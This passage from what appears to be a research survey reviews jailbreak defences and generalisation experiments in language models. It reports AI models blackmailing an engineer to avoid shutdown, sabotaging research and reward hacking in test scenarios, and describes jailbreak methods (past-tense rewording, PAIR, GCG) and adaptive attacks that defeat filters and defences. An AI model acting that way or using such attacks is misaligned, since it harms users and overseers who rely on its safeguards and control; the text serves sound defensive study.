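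Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons why past-tense attacks work better than future-tense ones. The training sets may contain more harmful requests about the future or about hypothetical events. Or the models may have correctly learned that questions about history are usually harmless. The o1 models, which reason before they answer, give some support to the second idea. In summaries of their reasoning, they often noted that a request might be harmful but went ahead because it was about the past. In those cases the model recognised the possible harm but applied the wrong rule.

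This gap is also hard to predict from how different the prompts look. Earlier research found that refusals often carry over between languages, but here they did not carry over from one tense to another.

Many of the o1 replies that counted as harmful were vague, such as general advice on writing an article when the request was for the article itself. OpenAI had also put a filter in front of these models. It blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, even though the researchers were not trying to beat it.

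Both o1 models date from 2024, so their results don't show how current systems would perform. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about crimes under US law, still includes the past-tense attack and tests it on newer models such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

### Adding past-tense examples to the training set

The researchers closed the gap easily once they knew about it. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the harmful requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. To limit over-refusal, they mixed in ordinary conversations from a public dataset. They then tested the models on the other 50 requests.

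Every mix had the same number of refusals, so a larger share of refusals meant fewer ordinary conversations. The second column gives the approximate number of conversations each share implies.

| Refusals in the mix | Ordinary conversations | ASR, past tense, 20 tries | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
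| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

(The 74% seems to come from all 100 requests, because some of the original model's other scores are odd percentages, which are impossible with 50. The comparison with the fine-tuned models is therefore approximate, but the drop is far too large for this to matter.)

The 2% mix compares well with Llama 3 8B, which had a similar ASR of 27% but refused 19% of the harmless requests. The other mixes stopped the attack almost completely but made the model much less useful. None of the mixes included harmless questions about the past, the natural look-alikes for this attack. The experiments on balance suggest that a few hundred of these might have limited over-refusal more than thousands of unrelated conversations did. They would also have tested over-refusal better than the 100 borderline harmless requests the researchers used, which covered the same topics as the attacks.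 A model that had learned to refuse questions about history in general could do reasonably well on those requests.

The test requests were new, but they used the same disguise as the training set. The result shows that a model can learn to resist a known attack when the topic is new, but not that the examples made the model any safer against new attacks.

### One try compared with twenty

Even a single past-tense version of each request got a harmful reply from GPT-4o 57% of the time. If every request had the same 57% chance on each try, and the tries were independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be

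(1 − 0.57)²⁰ ≈ 0.00000005

or about one in 21 million. The ASR after 20 tries would be practically 100%. The observed rate was 88%, so 12 of the 100 requests survived all 20 tries, which means that some requests are much harder than others.

Both figures would fit if the attack never worked on 12% of requests and worked 65% of the time on the rest. One try would then succeed on 0.88 × 0.65 = 57% of requests, and 20 tries would succeed on 88%. Real success rates surely vary more from request to request, but the ASR for most models did level off after about ten tries, as it would under this split. The attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking and fraud. It worked less often on harassment and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain words that reveal they are harmful in any tense.

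A defence can affect the two rates very differently. If a defence halved the 65% in this example, the ASR would fall from 57% to 29% with one try but would still be 88% with 20. A developer who reported only the one-try rate would seem to have halved the problem, even though an attacker who made 20 tries would succeed almost as often as before.

A request that gets no harmful reply in 20 tries may still get one with more tries. If each try has a 2% chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one is 33% in 20 tries and 87% in 100. On a different set of 50 requests, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got harmful replies from GPT-4o to all 50 with up to 100 tries each. Some of those successes may be judging errors, since more tries also give the judge more chances to call a harmless reply harmful.

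### Training for the same answer under any wording

Developers who add training examples of each new disguise are always responding to attacks that have already appeared. Consistency training aims more generally to make the model answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one. The developer needs pairs of plain and disguised prompts but no new replies, because the model's own answer to the plain prompt serves as the target.

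*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two versions of consistency training. The first trains the model to give the same output for a plain prompt and an altered version of it, using supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers to the plain prompts. The second trains it to have the same activations for both, meaning the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it reads the text. Matching outputs protected better against jailbreaks, while matching activations had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests. Matching outputs also keeps the training data current, because the present model writes the answers. Stored answers from an older model can be worse than those the present model would write.

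Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that SFT is the wrong way to do this because the model memorises the particular disguises in the training set. In their method the model being trained, the student, writes its own reply y to the disguised prompt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, sees the plain prompt and gives a probability for each token of the student's reply. The training signal for token t is

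δ_t = log P_student(y_t | disguised prompt, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(y_t | plain prompt, earlier tokens)

Training reduces the average of this difference over the student's replies, which is the KL divergence from student to teacher. Suppose that after a disguised request, the student starts its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. After the plain request, the teacher starts with "Sure" 1% of the time and "Sorry" 90% of the time. The difference in log probability is 4.1 for "Sure", which training makes less likely, and −2.2 for "Sorry", which training makes more likely. As the student changes, its replies change too, so training keeps correcting its current mistakes.

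Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with disguised versions from PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. For an adaptive test on 100 new requests, they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model by reinforcement learning, using the harmfulness of the defended model's replies as the reward. The defended models withstood the attack on about 99% of the requests. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is uncertain. According to the paper's abstract, the SFT versions withstood 87% of attacks, but according to its introduction, the attacker succeeded 87% of the time.

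An adaptive attack is a much harder test than a list of old jailbreaks, so the 99% is impressive. But the attacker was a model with 7 billion parameters and a fixed amount of training, and a stronger one might have found more successful attacks. Scores on science questions, instruction-following and mathematics held up better than with SFT, which in one case lowered the mathematics score by 28 points. Those tests don't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless stories and role-play. That is a real risk when every disguised prompt in the jailbreak training set is harmful, as WildJailbreak's harmful-only mix showed.

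The method also assumes that the original model answers the plain request correctly. If that model would help someone read a neighbour's letters when asked directly, consistency training teaches it to help however the request is worded.

### Defences that act on activations or attention heads

Other defences adjust the model's activations while it reads a prompt, without changing its parameters. The usual method, steering, adds numbers to the activations to push the model towards a refusal. It is difficult to do this for jailbreaks without also doing it for harmless prompts, and most methods learn the difference from examples of jailbreaks.

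Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, tested how well one such method, AlphaSteer, protects a model against families of attack missing from its training examples. They trained it for Mistral 7B on one, two, three or all of six attack families, and an automatic scorer rated the harmfulness of the model's replies from 0% to 100%. Replies to PAIR attacks scored 63% without a defence and 38% with AlphaSteer trained only on GCG attacks. Adding a second and then a third family lowered the score only to 37% and 36%. When the examples included PAIR, the score fell to 8%.

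Training AlphaSteer on one unrelated family of attacks removed more than a third of the harm from PAIR, so its protection carried over in part. Adding two more families made almost no further difference, and the large improvement came only when the training included examples of PAIR itself.

The researchers' own method uses no jailbreaks. They started with the activations that plain harmful requests produce when the model refuses them. They then searched for changes to these activations that would turn the refusal into compliance, as a successful jailbreak does. A small network learned to push the altered activations back towards refusal while leaving those of harmless prompts in place. The researchers alternated between searching and training, so the network kept training on new cases that it couldn't yet handle.

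All six attack families were therefore new to this defence. The average harm score fell from 60% to 5% for Mistral 7B, from 33% to 4% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 15% to 4% for Llama 3 8B. AlphaSteer achieved about the same results when it had examples of every family. Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful rose from 2% to 21% for Mistral and from 7% to 17% for Llama, though AlphaSteer raised them to about 25% for both.

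Chen and colleagues also ran adaptive versions of GCG against their defence on Mistral. The harm score rose from 7% to 13%, and to 16% when the attacker could use the defence's internals. The undefended model scored 63%. They did not run a similar test with the other five attack families in that experiment, and one of those or another attack might adapt better than GCG.

A defence can intervene more selectively at attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. A model has hundreds or thousands of them. *ASGuard* (2025) describes a defence that first looks for the heads involved in a particular attack, such as past-tense rewording, and then rescales their output. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that chooses the heads and learns the scaling at the same time, and adjusts the scaling to the prompt.

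Obidov and colleagues trained both defences for five open models on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful ones were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. The test had nine attack types, six of them absent from training. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Defence | ASR, 30 training examples | ASR, 120 training examples | Over-refusal, 120 examples |
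|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 28.8% | 8.6% |
| ASGuard | 20.5% | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| AttentionSwitch | 3.4% | 0.9% | 13.0% |

ASGuard's average combines very different results across models. With 120 examples, it cut the attack success rate on OpenChat 3.5 from 57% to 2%, but that model then refused over a third of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. On DeepSeek 7B and Vicuna 13B, it lowered the attack success rate by only one or two percentage points. A rival team ran this test, and ASGuard was designed for specific attacks, so the results may understate how well it can work.

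Five of the six unseen attack types are also similar to GCG, which was in the training set, because they use a model's gradients to search for a string of tokens. Only PAIR belongs to a clearly different family. In a separate test with adaptive versions of GCG and PAIR, AttentionSwitch had an average ASR of 15% after training on plain requests alone, compared with 34% for ASGuard and 41% without a defence. The reduction is useful, but 15% is still far above 1%.

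### Different models fail on different prompts

All of these studies test a handful of models and usually one trained copy of each. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* examines how much a result would change if someone trained the same model again from scratch. Repeating pretraining is normally too expensive, but the researchers used a public collection of 75 small models with a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. Models trained on the same dataset differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text. The researchers gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, producing 150 models.

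Every model then wrote 20 replies to each of about 3,200 disguised harmful prompts, and a classifier identified the refusals. A model's profile is the share of its replies to each prompt that were not refusals. A correlation of 1 between two profiles would mean that this share varies across prompts in the same pattern for both models, even if one model refuses more often overall.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
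|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly identical weaknesses. Models from separate runs on the same data differed far more, and using different data increased the difference only slightly. Even unrelated models have highly correlated weaknesses because some templates work on nearly every model. When the researchers subtracted each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty, using the human-written jailbreaks, the gap in correlation between models that shared a run and models that didn't grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

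They also repeated three models' safety training with different safety data. This moved the profiles somewhat further, as the earlier comparison of safety sets showed, but the gap between shared and separate pretraining runs stayed about the same, at 0.178 compared with 0.175.

The most effective attack on one model may not be the most effective on another. The researchers tested 91 attack templates on pairs of models. The same template was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, and in 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A developer who finds and fixes the worst jailbreak for one model therefore can't assume that the next model will have the same one, even if the training recipe hasn't changed.

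However, strong attacks mostly stay strong. When the researchers took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another run, the prompts worked 93% as often. Testing one model is therefore a fair way to identify attacks that are dangerous in general, though it doesn't reliably identify the most dangerous attack for a particular model.

Overall vulnerability followed a different pattern. The pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for about a third, and the order of the safety examples for about a fifth, though the margins of error are wide. But if shuffling the examples has a noticeable effect, a difference of a few percentage points between two training sets may be chance when each was used for only one run. Many of the comparisons in the experiments on balance and diversity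 have this problem.

The models in this study are tiny by current standards, and the researchers counted replies that weren't refusals without checking whether they were harmful. The experiment would be hard to repeat on a large commercial model because it would mean paying for pretraining several times.

### Adversarial training and the min-max objective

If the worst attack differs from model to model, it makes sense to look for it in the model that is being trained. This is the idea of adversarial training, which has the objective

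minimise over θ: average over x of [ maximise over a in A: −log P_θ(refusal | a(x)) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a harmful request, A is a set of possible attacks, and a(x) is the request after attack a. The inner step finds the attack that makes the model least likely to refuse. The outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model refuses despite that attack. The two steps alternate, and developers add a separate term for harmless prompts so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

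Ordinary training on a list of attacks replaces the maximum with an average over the list. Suppose the list has three attacks, and the model refuses a given request with probability 99% under two of them and 50% under the third. The losses are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.69, which average 0.24. Under a fourth attack, outside the list, suppose the model refuses only 5% of the time. The loss there is 3.0, but training leaves it out of the average. A search over a wider set of attacks could find the fourth one, and the outer step would then train the model against it.

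Searching through text is slow, because the number of possible prompts is enormous and each candidate has to go through the model. Latent adversarial training therefore searches among activations instead. It changes the hidden vector h at one layer to

h′ = h + λ · ε / ‖ε‖

where ε is a direction and λ sets the size of the change. In the most common version, the inner step chooses the ε that makes a particular harmful reply most likely, and the outer step trains the model to refuse in spite of it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, object that aiming at one fixed reply produces attacks that are all alike, whereas real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of harmful reply, including stories and code. Their inner step looks for several directions at once and favours those that change the model's later activations strongly and in different ways.

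The steering experiments by largely the same team support this objection. When their search targeted one fixed opening for the reply, the simulated attacks resembled only some of the real attack families, and the defence was weaker than with an open-ended search.

Tests of a defence are more informative when attackers can adapt their attacks to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) developed attacks against 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests had usually found success rates near zero.

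Several of those defences trained the model on a collection of known attacks that stayed the same as the model changed. Once the model refuses every example, the loss is close to zero and training stops, whatever rule the model has learned. An attacker who studies the finished model can then look for attacks that the collection left out. The model will still do well if the developer tests it on more examples from the same collection.

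Attacks generated during training adapt to the model. Once the model resists one attack, the inner search shifts to others that still work, so a low loss at the end means that an intensive search failed to find a weakness. Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson from image recognition, where training on precomputed attacks failed repeatedly and only training on attacks generated during the process produced robust models.

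Testing a model with an automated search for attacks gives assurance only against attacks that the search could have found. R2D2, the model with the worst results in the past-tense study, had been adversarially trained against attacks generated by GCG. It complied with 98% of the past-tense requests after 20 tries, compared with 23% of the direct ones. A search for odd strings of tokens was unlikely to find a plain question about history. Search methods are also less reliable for text than for images, and Nasr and colleagues found that people still break defences that automated attacks do not.

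### Rapid response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some attacks will always get through. It proposes that the developer watch for successful attacks and update the defence as soon as one appears, instead of trying to build a model that resists everything.

The researchers tested the defence against six attack strategies, including PAIR, encoded requests and long conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic. For each strategy, they gave the defence one or a few successful examples. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations that kept the style of an example but changed the harmful request, a step the researchers call proliferation. Their best method used these variations and ordinary user messages to fine-tune a guard model that screens each prompt, leaving the chatbot itself unchanged.

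After the defence saw one example of each attack strategy, the attack success rate on new attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240, averaged over systems built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It fell by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions of the strategies that the defence had not seen, such as versions with a different code or misspelled words. A method that needed less computation, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules to filter out the attacks, did almost as well on the original strategies but much worse on the modified ones.

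Generating more variations of each example improved the guard a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. This is some further evidence that a model can learn a lot from a few real examples if the training set includes enough variations of them, at least when the task is to recognise an attack.

Refusals of ordinary messages hardly rose. The researchers had set the guard's threshold to keep these refusals steady, and it probably helped that the harmless training messages came from the same collection as the test messages. That collection consists of everyday requests to ChatGPT, so it contains few harmless messages that resemble attacks, which are the ones an updated guard would be most likely to block.

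The modified strategies also closely resemble the observed ones. The researchers chose the changes themselves and did not search for ones that would defeat the updated guard, so the factor of 15 applies to a moderately inventive attacker. A wholly new strategy would get through until someone noticed it.

How much that delay matters depends on the harm. Rapid response is well suited to misuse that takes many successful attempts, such as running a large fraud, because the developer can step in after the first few. It offers much less protection against someone who needs only one dangerous answer and gets it before the update.

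## Experiments on whether trained behaviour spreads to unrelated situations

Even users who aren't attacking a model put it in situations that its training examples never covered, where its behaviour depends on what it has generalised from those examples. Researchers study this by training a model on one narrow kind of example and testing it on something very different. The tests usually aren't designed to break the model, so good behaviour is only weak evidence that it would resist an adaptive attack. They are better at revealing unintended side effects of training.

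### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The tuned model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control from the original experiment. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on nearly identical vulnerable code, but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misconduct largely disappeared. The code alone can't explain this difference, since what changed was the apparent reason for writing it.

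The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on a list of 48 that they had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. In these tests, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes garbled text.

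Training on wrong answers in ordinary subjects can also cause broad misalignment, even without insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they also generated correct answers, obviously wrong ones and subtly wrong ones. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the subjects, but not after training on correct ones. When a user wanted ideas for making money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to catch when checking training data.

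Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with reinforcement learning when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned only from scores, so it wasn't copying text from a misaligned model. The researchers conclude that training needs very little information to make a model broadly misaligned, perhaps because pretraining has already produced something like broad misalignment.

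### Explanations for the spread

According to the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining to write in the voice of many kinds of people, including cruel and sarcastic ones. When it is later trained on bad advice, writing more like such a character makes that advice more probable, which lowers the training loss. The model also picks up the character's other habits.

Wang and colleagues found support for this in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features researchers can strengthen or weaken one at a time. One feature was more active in all their misaligned models, and it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and weakening it in the tuned models suppressed them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment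 with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues ran similar tests on four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time.

Another explanation is that the parameter changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. Nadaf compared the two explanations by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. The model became more misaligned than the separate effects of the four subjects would predict. This fits the idea that bad advice on several subjects gives the model stronger evidence about the kind of author who wrote it. The result also means that diversity, which developers want in good examples, can make bad examples more harmful.

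Nadaf's results come from a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on which the original control did not lower the rate of misaligned answers. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for copies trained on the security-course version. Insecure code had the larger effect, as expected, only in the first training step, when it shifted probability towards misaligned answers slightly more than the security-course version did.

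Other results suggest that the model isn't simply adopting one villainous character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of narrow misconduct. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems.

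The form of the bad data also affects whether misalignment spreads. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic prompts and replies with the same content did. This may be because the synthetic replies cast the assistant itself as the villain, while the stories describe villains from outside.

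### The share of bad data

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad replies in a training set of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice but not until 75% for insecure code. The feature linked to bad characters was already much more active at 5%, although no misaligned answers appeared in the tests at that level. Wang and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, because earlier work had changed models' behaviour by deliberately poisoning a much smaller share of the data.

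Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data may limit the spread of bad behaviour. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on three kinds of bad advice, including chat data each time. Only one of the six resulting models was significantly misaligned (at a rate of 18%). The paper attributes this result to the chat data, because the same kinds of bad advice had caused broad misalignment in earlier work.

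Good examples can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

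### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes the replies a developer wants a model to learn from also contain a fault, and discarding them would lose the good part. In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps these replies and trains the model on them with a system prompt that asks for the fault, then removes that prompt when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

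The SFT loss gives a rough idea of why this works. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of starting its reply in Spanish after an ordinary prompt and a 90% chance after a prompt that asks for Spanish. SFT pushes up a likely opening less than an unlikely one, so its push towards Spanish is about ten times weaker when the prompt asks for it. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that asking for a trait makes it less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

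They then tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and the third only odd tastes in art and music, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts substantially reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In the insecure-code setting, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked. A similar prompt that didn't mention them had no such effect, so the protection comes from describing the fault and not just from adding a system prompt.

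This may also explain the result of the security-course control. When the user asks for vulnerable code to use in teaching, the request gives a reason for the vulnerabilities, so the model can learn to write such code with less change to the assistant's general character.

The protection is incomplete, as a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in Tan and colleagues' inoculated models. Wichers and colleagues, who developed the method independently in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly a prompt draws out the bad behaviour before training, the better training with that prompt suppresses it afterwards. Developers can therefore compare prompts without a full training run. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to draw out the bad behaviour in emergent misalignment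 settings, possibly because the original model refused.

### Adding a few contrasting examples

If every training example has the same inoculation prompt, the data does not show how the model should behave without it. The model may then show the fault after any prompt that looks similar, or show less of the good behaviour after ordinary prompts. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, call the unwanted appearance of the fault "leakage". Their remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, adds examples that show when the model should not display the fault.

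Each of their training sets had 5,000 examples, counting repeats. In 3,750 of them, the reply showed both the good trait and the fault, and the example included the inoculation prompt. The other 1,250 (25%) had replies that showed only the good trait. The researchers produced these by repeating 250 different examples, equal to 5% of the set. These examples used four kinds of system prompt in equal numbers: neutral instructions, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite of the fault, and explicit instructions not to show the fault. The last two are similar to harmless look-alikes in refusal training, because they resemble the inoculation prompt but call for a different reply.

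Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this in five settings, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On average, leakage fell to about the level of a model trained only on safe replies. They also measured emergent misalignment in the two settings with harmful advice, and in both it was lower than with ordinary inoculation prompting. With dangerous advice on extreme sports, it came close to its level before fine-tuning, but the improvement was smaller with risky financial advice.

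Repeating the same safe examples reduced leakage, but reliably strengthening the good trait took more distinct examples. Mistakenly putting safe replies in the inoculated group did little harm, while putting faulty replies in the safe group brought the leakage back, so the researchers advise inoculating any doubtful reply. The exact inoculation prompt still triggers the fault by design. The researchers haven't tested whether the protection survives later reinforcement learning.

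### Teaching Claude Why: good conduct with and without reasons

Several groups have reproduced emergent misalignment on open models. The largest experiments on the spread of good behaviour come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which built the models, chose the tests and reported the results. Both companies used some internal data and tests, so their experiments are hard to replicate exactly.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied agentic misalignment, meaning harmful acts by a model that uses tools such as email to carry out a task. In one fictional scenario, the model learns it will be shut down and finds private information it could use to blackmail an engineer. Others give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

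The Claude 4 models sometimes did these things. The researchers mainly attribute this to a gap in the safety training, which at that time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think the model fell back, in the unfamiliar setting, on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation.

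The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of situations very similar to the tests. The assistant behaved well in every transcript, but the rate of misaligned behaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new replies using extra instructions about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The new replies more often explained why the harmful action was wrong. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3%.

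| Examples used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Size of set | Misaligned conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, good conduct | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Situations like the tests, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

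Training-set size does not explain the drop from 15% to 3%, because results were similar when the researchers cut the sets to 8,000 transcripts each. They attribute the drop to the reasons given in the replies. That is plausible, but the best extra instructions also told the model to be transparent, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people, so the new replies may have differed in other ways. A cleaner test would remove the reasons from the better replies and train on what was left, as the STAR-1 experiments did with written-out reasoning.

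More surprisingly, the "difficult advice" set in the last row of the table matched a set 28 times its size that closely imitated the tests. In the difficult advice set, a user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant only gives advice, and has no tools or dilemma of its own.

The quality of the replies was crucial here too. In the last step of preparing the set, Claude compared each reply with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of misaligned conduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Skipping the step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

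Training on imitations of a test can also make the test less useful. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this training lowered the measured rate of agentic misalignment without improving results on a separate automated assessment. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of that assessment. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitations of the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests themselves, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such imitations.

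### Varied settings and documents about the assistant

One of Anthropic's experiments tested the effect of more diverse training examples while keeping the users' requests fixed. The original reinforcement learning examples covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak with little or no system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of them. The tools were never useful for the request, and every conversation still had a human user. Even so, behaviour on the agentic tests improved faster during training. The researchers call the effect substantial in their introduction but "small but significant" in their results, which is the safer description.

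They also trained models on documents instead of conversations. These included discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. A large set of such documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning on a smaller model. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter and say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

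### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents might help because demonstrations underspecify the intended rule. A set of good replies shows what to do in some cases but fits many different reasons for doing it. The training losses leave the same ambiguity. The paper's method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents about its model spec, a text that sets out how it should behave and why.

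In one experiment, the fine-tuning data expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones. The researchers wrote two specs, one for each explanation, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data. When tested on other subjects, the copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other copy took more pro-American political positions. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

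Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment in two open models. They compared it with fine-tuning on written-out reasoning and good replies, a baseline adapted from part of an earlier method, deliberative alignment.

| Training | Misaligned conduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned conduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
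| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The fine-tuning examples were single-turn chats, so the test settings were new. The subject was less new, because the researchers had written the spec to give guidance on self-preservation and protecting one's goals, the motives the tests provoke. The result therefore shows that a model can apply principles from documents to unfamiliar situations, but not that documents on one subject improve conduct on another.

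The method reached the same performance with 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples, depending on the model and the type of example. This comparison excludes the 41 million tokens of spec documents. With enough examples that included reasoning, fine-tuning alone also brought Qwen3-32B's rate close to zero, so the extra stage may matter less for developers who can do a lot of fine-tuning.

The researchers also compared ways of writing the spec. They began with five rules and made two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misaligned behaviour, but explaining the values was more effective at stopping models from twisting their own safety policy to justify harmful acts. On Qwen2.5, the rate of such misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. On Qwen3, it fell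 from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

Training on documents can also create unwanted links between traits. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained two open models on text about fictitious characters with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having friends. The models showed neither trait after this training. The researchers then fine-tuned them only to explain science like a rubber duck, and the models also began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

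Across three such characters, the trait that fine-tuning had not targeted appeared in 23% to 93% of replies, but never after the same fine-tuning without the documents. Fine-tuning on a similar but different trait produced that trait in at most 10% of replies, so an ordinary test of the finished model could easily miss the connection. If stories about good AIs can spread good conduct, documents that happen to pair a harmless habit with a bad one can also spread the bad one.

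### Reinforcement learning for beneficial traits

OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads when training rewards it directly. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes a set of synthetic conversations covering 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations were set in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good reply, and the researchers chose difficult cases in which neither general helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough.

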